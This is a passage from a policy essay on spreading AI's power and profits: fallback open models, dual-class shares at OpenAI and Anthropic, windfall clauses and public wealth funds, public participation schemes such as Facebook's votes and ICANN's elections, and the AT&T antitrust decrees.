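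This is much cheaper. At $2 an hour, Apertus's six million chip-hours would cost about $12 million, though staff and failed experiments would add to that. A country could also skip training and keep enough machines to run somebody else's open model, plus a few people who know how to adapt it. It would then have a fallback if a supplier cut it off, and a better position when negotiating prices.

The main objection is that a weak fallback may not be credible. A cybersecurity agency facing attackers who use the latest models can't rely on a two-year-old one. As frontier models improve, refusing the best one also means giving up more capability each year, so the fallback needs regular updates. Those updates may depend on foreign developers continuing to publish weights.

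Many other public services only need a fallback that is good enough for a while. When Anthropic shut off Fable in June 2026, a tax office with a tested open model on its own servers could have kept answering letters that evening, more slowly and perhaps with more mistakes. Without one, it would have had to find another supplier or wait until July 1.

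## Sharing AI profits

A country that can't build the best AI models could still claim some of the profits from them, which Seger and colleagues call the democratization of profits. An ordinary share in a company carries the right to part of the profit and to vote on who runs the company. Lawyers can easily give these rights to different people, and most plans for sharing AI profits transfer the income but not the votes.

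Suppose a company has 100 shares. Its founder holds 10 of them, with ten votes each, and the public holds 90, with one vote each. The founder has 100 of the 190 votes, or 52.6 percent, and wins every election while receiving a tenth of the dividends. More generally, a founder who owns a fraction f of the shares, with k votes each, has

kf / (kf + 1 − f)

of the votes. This exceeds one half as soon as f exceeds 1 / (k + 1), which is about 9.1 percent when k is ten. If the company doubled its dividend, the public would receive nine-tenths of the increase and still be unable to remove the founder.

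Such arrangements are increasingly common. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites the finance professor Jay Ritter's finding that 41 percent of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. The average over the previous 45 years was about 10 percent. Since 1980, technology companies with several classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class have trailed by 2.4. These returns may be a good reason to buy the shares, but they don't give shareholders more influence over the company.

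### Many owners, few voters

Even when every share has one vote, scattered owners may have little say. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means judged that managers who owned little of the business controlled 44 percent of the 200 largest American companies outside banking. AT&T, the telephone monopoly, had hundreds of thousands of shareholders, and the largest held less than 1 percent of its stock. Anyone who wanted to replace its managers had to pay to find and persuade thousands of strangers. The managers could send out voting forms at the company's expense, and shareholders who signed them gave their votes to people the managers had chosen. Berle and Means concluded that scattering ownership had made managers stronger.

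The lawyer Henry Manne replied in 1965 that shares in badly managed companies become cheap, so someone can buy enough of them to replace the managers. George Stigler and Claire Friedland (1983) studied companies from Berle and Means's time and found little sign that executives earned more where managers were in control. So managers may have had less freedom than Berle and Means feared. But a takeover requires a buyer to get enough votes, and a founder who holds most of them can block it by refusing to sell.

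Index funds separate the two rights in another way. An index fund buys shares in every company on a list, such as the 500 large American companies in the S&P 500. Savers receive the returns, and the fund's manager casts the votes. The law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst found that three managers (BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street) together held an average of 5.2 percent of each S&P 500 company in 1998 and 20.5 percent in 2017. They later found that the median combined stake was 21.9 percent in 2021. That gave the three managers about 25 percent of the votes cast, because many other shareholders don't vote. Their holdings have probably grown since, as savers have kept moving money into index funds.

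John Coates of Harvard Law School argues that about a dozen people might soon have practical power over most American public companies, which he calls "the problem of twelve". Bebchuk and Hirst worry more that fund managers will do too little to oversee executives. Suppose a manager holds $1 billion of a company's shares and charges savers 0.1 percent a year. If better oversight raised the company's value by 1 percent, the savers would gain $10 million, but the manager's yearly fee would rise by only $10,000, barely enough to pay for a few days of a lawyer's time.

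Large fund managers' votes can still decide a contest that another shareholder starts. In 2021 a small hedge fund called Engine No. 1, which owned about 0.02 percent of ExxonMobil, won three seats on its board because the large fund managers backed some of its candidates. At Meta, however, they would lose even if they all voted together against Mark Zuckerberg, who has about 60 percent of the votes with roughly 13 percent of the shares. BlackRock and Vanguard now let some savers choose how their funds vote, usually from a short list of policies. This gives those savers a little influence, but not at companies that one person controls, like Meta.

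### Alaska's dividend and Norway's oil policy

Alaska amended its constitution in 1976 to save at least a quarter of its oil royalties in a fund. Since 1982 it has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from the fund's earnings. The first dividend and the 2025 dividend were both $1,000, although prices had more than tripled. The money matters a lot to poor families, but it gives them no say over what oil companies do.

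Alaskans do have a say through elections, but they have twice voted the way the oil companies wanted. In 2013 the legislature cut oil taxes. Opponents forced a referendum the next year, oil companies paid for most of the campaign to keep the cut, and voters narrowly kept it. In 2020 voters also rejected an increase in oil taxes. They may have believed that lower taxes would keep up oil production, so these votes don't prove that the companies' spending decided the results. Still, more than thirty years of dividends had not made most voters willing to overrule the companies.

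Norway pays no such dividend. It taxes oil companies' profits at 78 percent and lets them deduct their costs, so the state in effect bears most of the cost of each project and takes most of the gain. It also owns two-thirds of the oil company Equinor and holds direct stakes in many fields. The state's net oil income goes into a fund worth roughly $2 trillion, which invests only abroad. As a rule, the government spends no more than the fund's expected return, about 3 percent a year.

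In Norway, licensing and state ownership did the most to limit oil companies' power. A company needs a license to explore and the government's approval to develop a field. For about two decades, the state normally took at least half of each new license, mostly through Statoil, as Equinor was then called. This gave the government its own engineers, who knew what a field cost to run and could take over if a foreign company left. The oil tax transferred an enormous amount of money to the state but gave it no say over individual projects. The oil fund shares that money with future Norwegians, and its spending rule restrains the government more than the companies.

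Norwegian oil companies still have influence. When oil prices collapsed in 2020, they lobbied for temporary tax relief and got it. Norway was also a stable democracy with a capable civil service before it found oil. In a dictatorship, state ownership could give the ruler more power.

### Promises to give profits away

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) proposed that AI companies sign a binding promise to donate part of any enormous future profits. In the version that Seger and colleagues describe, the obligation might begin when a company's yearly profit passes 1 percent of world output. The money would go to a "Distributor", which could fund charities, build infrastructure or pass the money to governments.

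World output is more than $110 trillion a year, so the threshold would be over $1.1 trillion. Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026, before any costs, was about a sixteenth of that. A company so far below the threshold gives up little by signing, which is part of the promise's appeal. But it could control who gets its best models for years before it owed anything, and it would keep that control afterwards. It would also be hard to beat in court if it decided not to pay.

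OpenAI once had a similar limit. Investors could receive at most a fixed multiple of their investment, up to 100 times, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains that OpenAI abolished these caps in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received an ordinary 26 percent stake instead.

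The exchange could help or hurt the nonprofit, depending on how much OpenAI earns. Suppose investors had put in $10 billion, all under the 100-times cap, so that they could receive up to $1 trillion. If OpenAI's total payouts are X trillion dollars, the old nonprofit would get X − 1 once X passes 1, and the new foundation gets 0.26X. The two are equal when

X = 1 / 0.74 ≈ 1.35.

If OpenAI paid out half a trillion dollars, the foundation would receive $130 billion, while the old nonprofit would have received nothing. If it paid out $5 trillion, the foundation would receive $1.3 trillion, while the old nonprofit would have received $4 trillion. The cap was therefore worth most if OpenAI became one of the richest organizations in history, which is also when its power would be most worrying. The foundation does have a warrant that entitles it to more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more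 than tenfold over 15 years. OpenAI didn't disclose how many shares, so outsiders can't fully compare the two arrangements.

The public has so far received very little of the OpenAI Foundation's wealth. At the end of 2025 its holdings were worth about $167 billion, including $26.8 billion in rights to shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). That made it the richest charity in the United States. It gave away about $41 million in 2025. 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) reports that it approved another $1 billion in the eight months to December 2026, or about 0.6 percent of those holdings.

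### Who votes at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic both give control to people who may have little or no claim on the profits. The table is based on OpenAI's *Our structure*, which lists the stakes as of October 2025, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, which it filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public.

| Holder | Share of income | Control |
|---|---|---|
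| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | Appoints and can replace every director |
| Microsoft | About 27% of OpenAI | Appoints no directors |
| OpenAI's employees and other investors | 47% | Appoint no directors |
| Anthropic's seven co-founders | About 10% | 50.1% of general votes through one special share |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects most directors |
| Holders of Anthropic's Class A shares | In proportion to shares | 49.9% of general votes between them |
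| Holders of Anthropic's Class N shares, including Amazon and Google | In proportion to shares | Almost no votes |

The OpenAI Foundation's control of the company doesn't depend on its 26 percent stake. The campaigners Bracy and Aguilar (2026) point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that a special share lets the foundation sell its whole stake and still choose the company's board. In principle this protects the foundation's mission from investors. But when the new structure began, all but one of the foundation's directors, including the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, also sat on the company's board. Directors who serve on both boards are unlikely to use the foundation's power to overrule decisions they made at the company.

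Public officials won some limits on OpenAI. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, announced that the company's directors may not consider shareholders' financial interests when making decisions about safety and security. The foundation's safety committee can also stop the release of a model. These powers could constrain OpenAI more than any donation would, if the committee is willing to use them.

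Formal power over a company can still fail. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on November 17, 2023. The board had the votes it needed, but employees revolted and investors applied pressure. Four days later, Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. The company needed its employees, who could threaten to quit, and its investors, who could withhold money. Altman reportedly took no shares in the 2025 restructuring, so he also shows that a person can have a great deal of power over a company but little direct claim on its profits.

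Anthropic's founders have protected their control more thoroughly than the founder in the worked example. Lichtenberg reports that each owns about 240 million Class A shares, or 1.68 billion in total. Another block of 846.8 million shares is about 5 percent of the company, so the founders must own about 10 percent. The founder in the example would lose control after selling a tenth of a stake that size. Anthropic's founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, but this would not reduce the special share's votes. Popular AI (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that issuing more Class A shares would not dilute those votes either.

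However, the founders control the special share's votes only if most of them agree. Otherwise, those votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A shareholders' votes. The special share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a separate check at Anthropic. Its trustees, who include former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, are meant to be independent and have no financial interest in the company. They elect most of the board but don't manage the company or set its strategy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, and expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, adds that trustees choose their own successors and that the trust agreement isn't public. Control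 is therefore less concentrated at Anthropic than at Meta, where one person can win every vote, but neither the founders nor the trustees answer to anyone outside the company.

Buying shares in an AI company does little to reduce the concentration of power. Anthropic warns in its filing that Class A shareholders will usually have no effect on the result of a shareholder vote. On November 18, it priced 980 million of these shares at $83 each, for a total of about $81 billion (Anthropic, 2026). It set aside up to 20 percent of them for ordinary investors, according to Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*. The shares set aside are at most a little over 1 percent of the company. Anthropic has also put nonvoting shares equal to about 5 percent of the company, worth some $70 billion at that price, into its own Public Benefit Fund.

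Google's non-voting stake in Anthropic was worth roughly $135 billion in June, according to Nolan (2026). Google also owns many of the chips that Anthropic rents, which gives it a source of influence apart from its shares.

There is a reasonable case for not giving shareholders votes. Investors who want quick profits might press a company to release a dangerous model. One vote per share would also be undemocratic, because people with more money would have more votes and most of the people a model affects would have none.

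### Public stakes in AI companies

A government could hold shares in AI companies on behalf of everyone. In June 2026 President Trump said that the US government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes*, 2026). OpenAI had reportedly spent more than a year discussing a donation of 1 to 5 percent of its shares. The shares would start a Public Wealth Fund, which would pass returns on to citizens (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*). Altman then suggested that every leading AI company give 5 percent (Moon, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, 2026, citing the Financial Times). A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would give the public half of the major AI companies, a holding worth about $7 trillion.

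If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, a 5 percent stake would be worth $50 billion, or about $147 for each of 340 million Americans. A 4 percent return would pay each of them about $6 a year. Sanders's fund would hold about $20,600 per person and pay each about $820 a year, close to Alaska's recent dividend.

Neither proposal would necessarily give the public control. If the government held 5 percent of OpenAI's ordinary shares, the foundation would still appoint the board. Even half of Anthropic's Class A shares would carry only about 25 percent of the general votes and no say over the directors whom the trust elects. To gain control, the government would have to change the companies' rules as well as take their shares. Sanders cites the Norwegian and Alaskan funds as precedents, but Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, objects that AI companies are very different from the industries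 that finance those funds. One difference is that the oil under Norway's seabed already belonged to the state, which could set terms before anyone drilled, whereas AI companies already have owners and have written their own rules.

A stake could even make the government less willing to constrain these companies. Zuckerman suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that Anthropic and OpenAI may want a public shareholder as insurance against regulation. A government that earns more when AI profits rise has a reason to regulate AI companies lightly, and citizens who receive a yearly check may also prefer light regulation. If the shares did carry votes, an administration could use them to favor its allies. A fund could reduce both dangers by holding shares without votes and leaving regulation to an independent agency, but then it would share only revenue.

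### Whether an income gives people power

Defenders of cash payments can fairly reply that money is itself a kind of power. The philosopher Karl Widerquist calls it "the power to say no". Someone with an independent income can turn down a bad job, leave a cruel employer or give money to a campaign. Suppose a worker spends $2,000 a month and has $3,000 saved. Without a job, her savings would last six weeks. A payment of $1,000 a month would make them last three months, and a payment of $2,000 would cover her spending indefinitely. Employers who know this may have to offer her better terms.

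In the largest American test of the idea, which Altman helped to fund, researchers gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and compared them with 2,000 who received $50 a month. Eva Vivalt and colleagues (2024) found that recipients worked one to two hours a week less but did not end up in noticeably better jobs. David Broockman and colleagues studied the same people and found little or no effect on their political participation. Recipients therefore gained some freedom to refuse work, but there is only weak evidence that they gained influence over anyone else. However, the payments were temporary and reached few people in any one place, so employers did not need to change their terms for everyone, as they might if all their workers could afford to leave.

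*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, raises a deeper problem. It draws on the resource curse, the tendency of some governments funded by oil to neglect their people because they don't need a productive population to tax. Drago and Laine fear that AI that can do most jobs would put every government and large company in that position. Workers would lose the leverage that strikes give them, and although payments might keep them comfortable, they'd depend on the goodwill of whoever paid.

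The evidence for the resource curse is mixed. Michael Ross (2001) found that oil-rich countries tended to be less democratic, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods and found that oil did not generally make them less democratic. Norway is the obvious exception to the curse, which Drago and Laine attribute to its strong institutions.

American pensioners are a harder case for Drago and Laine's argument. Most don't work and many live mainly on Social Security, yet politicians are afraid to cut it. In *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003), the political scientist Andrea Campbell argues that the program made older Americans unusually active voters by giving them a benefit to defend and the means to do so. People who live on transfers can therefore bargain well if the payer needs their votes. Drago and Laine could answer that the US government still depends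 on millions of taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Nobody knows whether elections would constrain a government that depended only on a few AI companies.

For now, a payment is safest when the people who receive it can vote against politicians who would cut it, and even that may not be enough. In 2016 Alaska's governor, Bill Walker, vetoed about half of that year's dividend, and the state's supreme court later ruled that the legislature must approve the money every year. In 2018 Alaskans elected Mike Dunleavy, who had promised to restore the full amount, but the legislature has usually paid less than the old formula would give. A Kenyan who received a check from an American AI fund would have less protection than Alaskans do, because she couldn't vote in American elections.

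## Public participation in governing AI

That Kenyan could still gain a say if the AI company let outsiders take part in its decisions. Several AI companies have experimented with this since 2023. How much power participants gain depends mainly on what the company is required to do with their input.

In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Aviv Ovadya and colleagues sort arrangements for public participation in governing AI into six levels, modeled on the levels of automation for self-driving cars. The table applies these levels to an imaginary company that needs rules on how far its AI may try to persuade people.

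| Level | What the public process does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The company writes the rules |
| 1 | Informs | A panel makes recommendations, which the company interprets as it likes |
| 2 | Specifies | A panel writes rules, which take effect unless the company vetoes them by a procedure fixed in advance |
| 3 | Binds | A panel writes rules that the company can't veto if they are legal and feasible |
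| 4 | Starts automatically | A binding panel meets whenever a set event occurs, such as the launch of a new model |
| 5 | Governs itself | Public bodies also decide when and how panels meet |

A company can be at different levels for different decisions. Up to level 3, the company chooses the question and can stop holding panels, so it may allow binding answers only on matters where it doesn't mind being overruled.

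### Surveys and public constitutions

Anthropic trains its models partly with Constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges its own answers against a written list of principles, called a constitution. In 2023, Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, let members of the public write one. About 1,000 Americans proposed rules for an AI and voted on one another's proposals, contributing 1,127 statements and casting 38,252 votes (Huang, Siddarth et al., *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). The researchers then chose statements based on the votes, grouped and rewrote them by hand, and trained a model on the result (*C3AI*, 2025).

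*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the experiment promising but warns that it is a kind of majority rule. The scoring method reduced this problem. Software sorted participants into two groups that tended to vote alike, then multiplied the shares of each group that agreed with a statement. If 90 percent of one group and 10 percent of the other agreed, the statement scored 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If 60 percent of both agreed, it scored 0.36. The second statement would rank higher even if the first group had 800 of the 1,000 members, in which case the first statement would have 74 percent support overall and the second 60 percent. A minority too small or scattered to form its own group could still be outvoted every time.

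The model trained on the public's constitution did as well as a comparison model on language and mathematics, and showed less social bias. But it was a research model, and Anthropic used only one of the public's clauses, which encouraged respect for disability rights, to train a Claude model that customers could use. *Democratic AI is Possible* rates the experiment at level 1 and says it could have reached level 2 if Anthropic had decided beforehand on its criteria for accepting or rejecting the results.

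The Odyssean Institute, which promotes citizen deliberation, doubts that participants knew enough about language models to write useful rules, citing statements such as "AI should be more convenient." It also objects that the constitution affected only one part of training, so participants had to accept the rest of the model.

OpenAI's first effort, Democratic Inputs to AI, gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to test ways of collecting the public's views. The Odyssean Institute notes that their work was purely advisory and had no connection to OpenAI's decisions about releasing models. OpenAI later asked the public about the Model Spec, the document it uses to specify how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that more than 1,000 people worldwide largely agreed with the document, and that the company made changes in places where they disagreed. This probably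 affected more users than Anthropic's single clause, but OpenAI chose which disagreements to act on. OpenAI's later explanation of the Model Spec still presents this work as helping to "keep humanity in control", although a survey doesn't give the public control if the company can ignore the results.

### Deliberation by a representative sample

People answering a survey may never have thought about the question before. Representative deliberation gives a sample of the population time to learn and argue first. The sample can be surprisingly small. For a random sample of n people from a large population, the margin of error on a yes-or-no question is roughly

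1 / √n.

The margin of error for a random sample of 1,000 people is about 3 percentage points, whether they represent a million people or a billion. This margin doesn't include any bias from who agrees to take part, and people who accept an invitation to spend a weekend discussing chatbots may differ from those who decline.

Meta's community forums use deliberative polling, which surveys participants before and after they discuss a subject in small groups. In October 2023, 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should treat their users, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2024). A year later, 887 people in five countries discussed AI agents.

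One question in the second of these forums was "how should AI agents provide proactive, personalized experiences for users?" Participants could tell Meta how to build such agents, but the question didn't cover whether Meta should build them at all.

Stanford publishes the results, and Meta says its teams use them to "inform product and policy decisions". This is again level 1, because Meta doesn't promise to follow any recommendation or to hold another forum. Publication at least lets outsiders compare what participants wanted with what Meta did.

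MediaPost's *Stanford, Meta Find Chatbots Are Ready For People* reports that participants in the 2023 forum became more receptive to AI as they discussed it, and suggests that advertisers could learn from this. A company might therefore hold forums to win people over. But the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) found that people who hadn't used ChatGPT were generally more cautious than those who had, and that the two groups usually moved toward each other's views. That looks more like people learning from one another than being won over by the company, though the company's choice of question could still have influenced both groups.

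### Facebook's votes, 2009 to 2012

Before it was called Meta, Facebook tried something more ambitious. In February 2009 it changed its terms so that it could keep using people's information after they left. Users protested, and Facebook withdrew the change and promised them a vote on future rules. Facebook (2009) said a result would be binding if more than 30 percent of active users took part. Decisions about products stayed outside the process. After the first vote, a proposal also needed 7,000 comments from users before it went to a vote, and only two of the next eleven proposals got that many, according to Engelmann, Grossklags and Papakyriakopoulos, in *A Democracy called Facebook?*

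| Vote | Participation | Result | Facebook's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | Over 600,000 of 200 million users | 74% for its proposal | Adopted the proposal |
| June 2012 | Under 0.4% of users | 87% against its proposal | Adopted the proposal |
| December 2012 | 668,872 of about 1.06 billion users | 88% against its proposal | Adopted the proposal, which abolished voting |

Turnout in all three votes fell far short of the 30 percent needed for a binding result, and Facebook got what it wanted each time. In 2009 it accepted a nonbinding result because voters had agreed with the company. ABC News' *Facebook To Adopt New Governing Documents* reported that Facebook said it might lower the threshold, but the threshold was still 30 percent in 2012. By December of that year, a binding result required about 318 million voters, roughly the population of the United States.

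Facebook's rule counted users who did not vote as consenting. *Our Site Governance Vote* (Schrage, 2012) reports an official count of 589,141 votes for the old rules and 79,731 for the new ones. If Facebook had needed a majority of voters to approve a change, it would have lost by more than seven to one.

Facebook had some reasonable grounds for ending the votes. It complained that the comment threshold rewarded quantity over quality (Schrage, 2012, *Proposed Updates to our Governing Documents*), and campaigners had indeed triggered the June vote by asking people to paste in a prepared message. Facebook also argued that regulators now held it to account, citing audits under a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission (Schrage, 2012, *The Facebook Site Governance Vote*). That argument has held up fairly well. The commission fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019 for breaking the settlement,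 while no user vote ever blocked a change.

But Facebook was partly responsible for the low turnout. Schrage says the company told people about the December vote by email and in their news feeds. Engelmann and colleagues studied 5,269 comments from the period and found many complaints that notices had gone to spam folders or arrived after the vote. Voters also had to accept or reject a single package that combined the end of voting with new message filters and the sharing of data from Instagram. Facebook already knew from an experiment on 61 million of its users during the 2010 congressional elections that messages about friends who had voted could raise turnout.

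### ICANN's elected directors

ICANN, the nonprofit that oversees the internet's domain names, let users elect some of its directors, a stronger power than voting on documents. Its founders planned for individual internet users to choose nine directors, and in October 2000 it held online elections for the first five, one from each region of the world. The organizers had expected perhaps 10,000 people to register, but 158,000 did, and the registration system couldn't cope. According to ICANN (2000), 76,502 people activated their memberships with a code sent by post, and 34,035 of them voted. The 44 percent turnout was far above Facebook's, but it counted only people who had made the effort to join.

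The elected directors had the same legal powers as the rest of ICANN's board. North American voters elected Karl Auerbach, an engineer who had campaigned as a critic of ICANN. When ICANN limited his access to its records, he sued under a California law that lets directors inspect them, and in 2002 he won. None of the AI companies' panels has given participants a right that a court would enforce.

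The Carter Center's *Report on the Global, On-Line, Direct Elections* judged the contest largely open and competitive, but found it virtually impossible to check the list of voters. In Africa 130 voters chose a director, while in Asia and the Pacific 17,745 did, so an African vote carried about 136 times as much weight. The election's designers accepted this imbalance because a single worldwide ballot might have left some regions without a director. They expected later elections for the other four seats to restore some balance.

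Those elections never took place. In March 2002 the board objected to the cost of global elections and to relying on "self-selected and largely unverifiable voters", whom an organized group could easily outnumber (ICANN's *ALSC Report and At Large*, 2002). The fear of capture was reasonable, since only 3,449 people had voted in North America and 1,725 supporters would have been a majority.

In June the board voted 18 to 0 to end direct elections. ICANN's chief executive, Stuart Lynn, said directors needed the knowledge to understand technical issues, while critics said the change would silence ordinary users (Associated Press' *Internet Oversight Body OKs Overhaul*). Auerbach was absent from the 19-member board's vote, which implies that the other four elected directors voted to abolish the system that had chosen them.

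Klein (2001), in *The feasibility of global democracy*, argued that the elections worked well enough to be worth improving. Better registration would have fixed some of the faults, and filling the remaining seats would have reduced the imbalance between regions. But five directors out of nineteen were too few to force either change. Since 2010, groups representing internet users have chosen one voting director, without a public election.

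### Decisions the company cannot override

Meta has promised to obey its Oversight Board, a group of outside experts, but only when the board rules on whether individual posts should stay up. *Democratic AI is Possible* rates these binding rulings at level 4 and the board's advice on general policy at level 1. When Meta loosened its hate speech rules in January 2025, the board criticized the company's haste but couldn't reverse the change. The board's members also don't represent the public.

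An AI company could go further by writing a public panel into its charter. The charter could, for example, bar the company from weakening its safety tests for new models without the consent of 1,000 randomly chosen people. It would also have to prevent anyone from repealing this clause without the panel's consent, and give someone outside the company the right to enforce it in court. Facebook's users and ICANN's voters had no protection against repeal, so the people they were meant to constrain could abolish their votes. Anthropic's trust has binding powers, but its trustees choose their own successors, so the public has no part in it.

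Random selection would avoid Facebook's turnout problem, since the panel would need answers from only 1,000 people. But a binding panel could make a serious mistake that the company would have to carry out, and it would be too slow to deal with an attack in progress. Explaining an unfixed security flaw to 1,000 strangers would also be unwise. A panel is better suited to setting standing rules, such as how much evidence of safety a company needs before a release.

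Ovadya and colleagues think the case for handing a decision to the public is strongest when the decision harms people outside the organization making it, when those people can't reasonably avoid the harm, and when the stakes justify the expense of a public process. Releasing a model that could help criminals attack hospitals would qualify, because patients can't opt out of the risk. Users who dislike a chatbot's default tone can change it or use another chatbot, so the choice of tone wouldn't qualify.

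### The case for using existing institutions

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich thinks most of this effort is misdirected. *Against "Democratizing AI"* (Himmelreich 2022) makes five objections to broader and deeper public participation in AI decisions. The first is that AI does not create the kind of demand for legitimacy that participation is supposed to meet. Participation would also duplicate existing forms of government and use a lot of resources. It would be "morally myopic", since the public can overlook moral problems and create new ones. Participation is also the wrong remedy for the injustices that lead people to call for it. Himmelreich would rather make government agencies and executives more democratic.

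The objection about resources is much stronger against mass votes than against panels. If each of Facebook's 1.06 billion users had spent ten minutes reading the December 2012 proposals, the reading would have taken 177 million hours, or about 88,000 years of full-time work. A panel of 1,000 people meeting for two eight-hour days takes 16,000 hours, or about eight years.

Whether public participation is redundant depends on how much of AI existing institutions can govern. Seger and colleagues discuss adapting these institutions, for instance by creating an AI agency modeled on the US Food and Drug Administration. They warn that such bodies can get stuck in political disputes and have authority only within their own borders. *Democratic AI is Possible* adds that companies know more about their systems than regulators do and can act faster, and that some governments are undemocratic.

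The shutdown of Fable in June 2026 supports only part of this reply. The US government acted three days after the model's launch, so governments aren't always slow. But American institutions would not have represented users abroad, however democratic they became. An international panel might have represented them if the company had been free to follow its advice, but a government order overrides a company's promises to its users.

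In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) identify eight skeptical arguments that they consider plausible but mistaken. A reader could accept their defense of the goal and still agree with Himmelreich about the means. A company can't repeal a law, and it has to obey even if it never agreed to take part. Legislation is therefore the more reliable way to constrain a company where the government answers to the people affected. A legislature could also combine the two approaches by convening a panel itself or requiring companies to follow one.

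### When consultation helps the company

Consultation can increase a company's power if it persuades the public or lawmakers that no stronger check is needed. In 2009 researchers called Facebook's first vote "democracy theatre" and suspected it was meant to "ward off future criticism", according to IT Pro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout*. *Democratic AI is Possible* similarly advises companies that democratic processes cost much less than regulation, a forced breakup or the loss of public trust.

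Suppose a law would cost a company $500 million a year and has a 40 percent chance of passing. If a $5 million public forum cut that chance to 30 percent, it would save the company an expected $50 million in the first year, even if the company ignored everything participants said. The public would have been able to give advice but would be less likely to get a binding rule.

A company's public forum is most likely to protect the company's power when the company chooses a question that poses little risk to it, keeps its veto, and then cites the forum as a reason for lawmakers not to regulate it. Lawmakers can guard against this by refusing to accept a forum in place of regulation unless its results bind the company.

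Published advice can also help a company's critics by giving them evidence of what an informed public wants, but only if someone is able to act on that evidence. In December 2012, public results showed that 88 percent of voters opposed Facebook's proposed changes, and the company adopted them the next day. Leaving was hard for most users because they had nowhere else to find their friends. The clearest case of Facebook backing down was in February 2009, when public protest made it withdraw its new terms before it had given users a vote.

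## Laws that open incumbents' assets or restrict open models

A court order is legally binding, unlike the user votes that Facebook could ignore. In 1956 such an order gave American companies free use of nearly eight thousand patents belonging to the Bell System, AT&T's telephone monopoly. Many start-ups benefited, yet Bell kept its hold on the market for telephone equipment.

### Free patents in a closed market

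In 1949, the US government sued to separate AT&T from its manufacturing company, Western Electric, and to split Western Electric into three competing companies. Western Electric made more than 90 percent of the country's telephone equipment. AT&T's local telephone companies bought all their equipment from it, so independent manufacturers had few customers. The government settled for a consent decree, an agreement that a court enforces, which let AT&T keep Western Electric. In return, AT&T had to license its 7,820 existing patents free of charge and stay out of every industry except telecommunications.

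*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017 working paper, published in a journal in 2020) measures how much other companies built on Bell's patents by counting citations, since an inventor who builds on an earlier patent has to cite it. It matches 4,533 Bell patents from before the lawsuit to 70,180 patents owned by others with the same publication year, field and number of citations up to 1949. Until 1954 the two groups gained citations at the same rate. From 1955 to 1960 each Bell patent received about 0.02 more citations a year from other companies than the expected 0.115, an increase of 17 percent.

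Young, small companies and individual inventors increased their citations of Bell's patents by 32 percent, and everyone else by about 6 percent. General Electric, Westinghouse and RCA, which already had licensing agreements with Bell, did not cite its patents more, so the free licenses probably caused the increase.

Almost none of the increase came from telephone equipment, although 42 percent of the patents belonged to that field. Anyone could now build a telephone with Bell's technology, but Bell's local companies refused to connect telephones that Western Electric hadn't made. To check whether the field had run out of ideas, Watzinger and colleagues looked at Bell's own telephone patenting, which showed no sign of slowing. The decree also kept Bell out of the industries where start-ups did well, so free patents alone might achieve less where their former owner can still enter the market.

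The government sued again in 1974, and this time the case ended in a breakup. In January 1984, AT&T's local telephone companies became seven independent regional companies. They had to connect every long-distance carrier on equal terms and could not manufacture equipment. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) compared patenting in the technologies Bell worked on with patenting in similar technologies it did not work on. After the breakup, patenting in Bell's fields rose by 19 percent relative to the others, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 7 to 31 percent. Bell's own patenting fell by 24 percent, but the number of its most important inventions did not.

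Purchasing records are better evidence of power than patents, which reveal little about it. Western Electric's share of the equipment that the former Bell companies bought fell from 92 percent in 1982 to 58 percent in 1986, and the number of American manufacturers of telephone equipment rose from 259 to 403 between 1982 and 1987. The local companies had become able to replace their supplier, and they did, but most households still couldn't replace their local telephone company.

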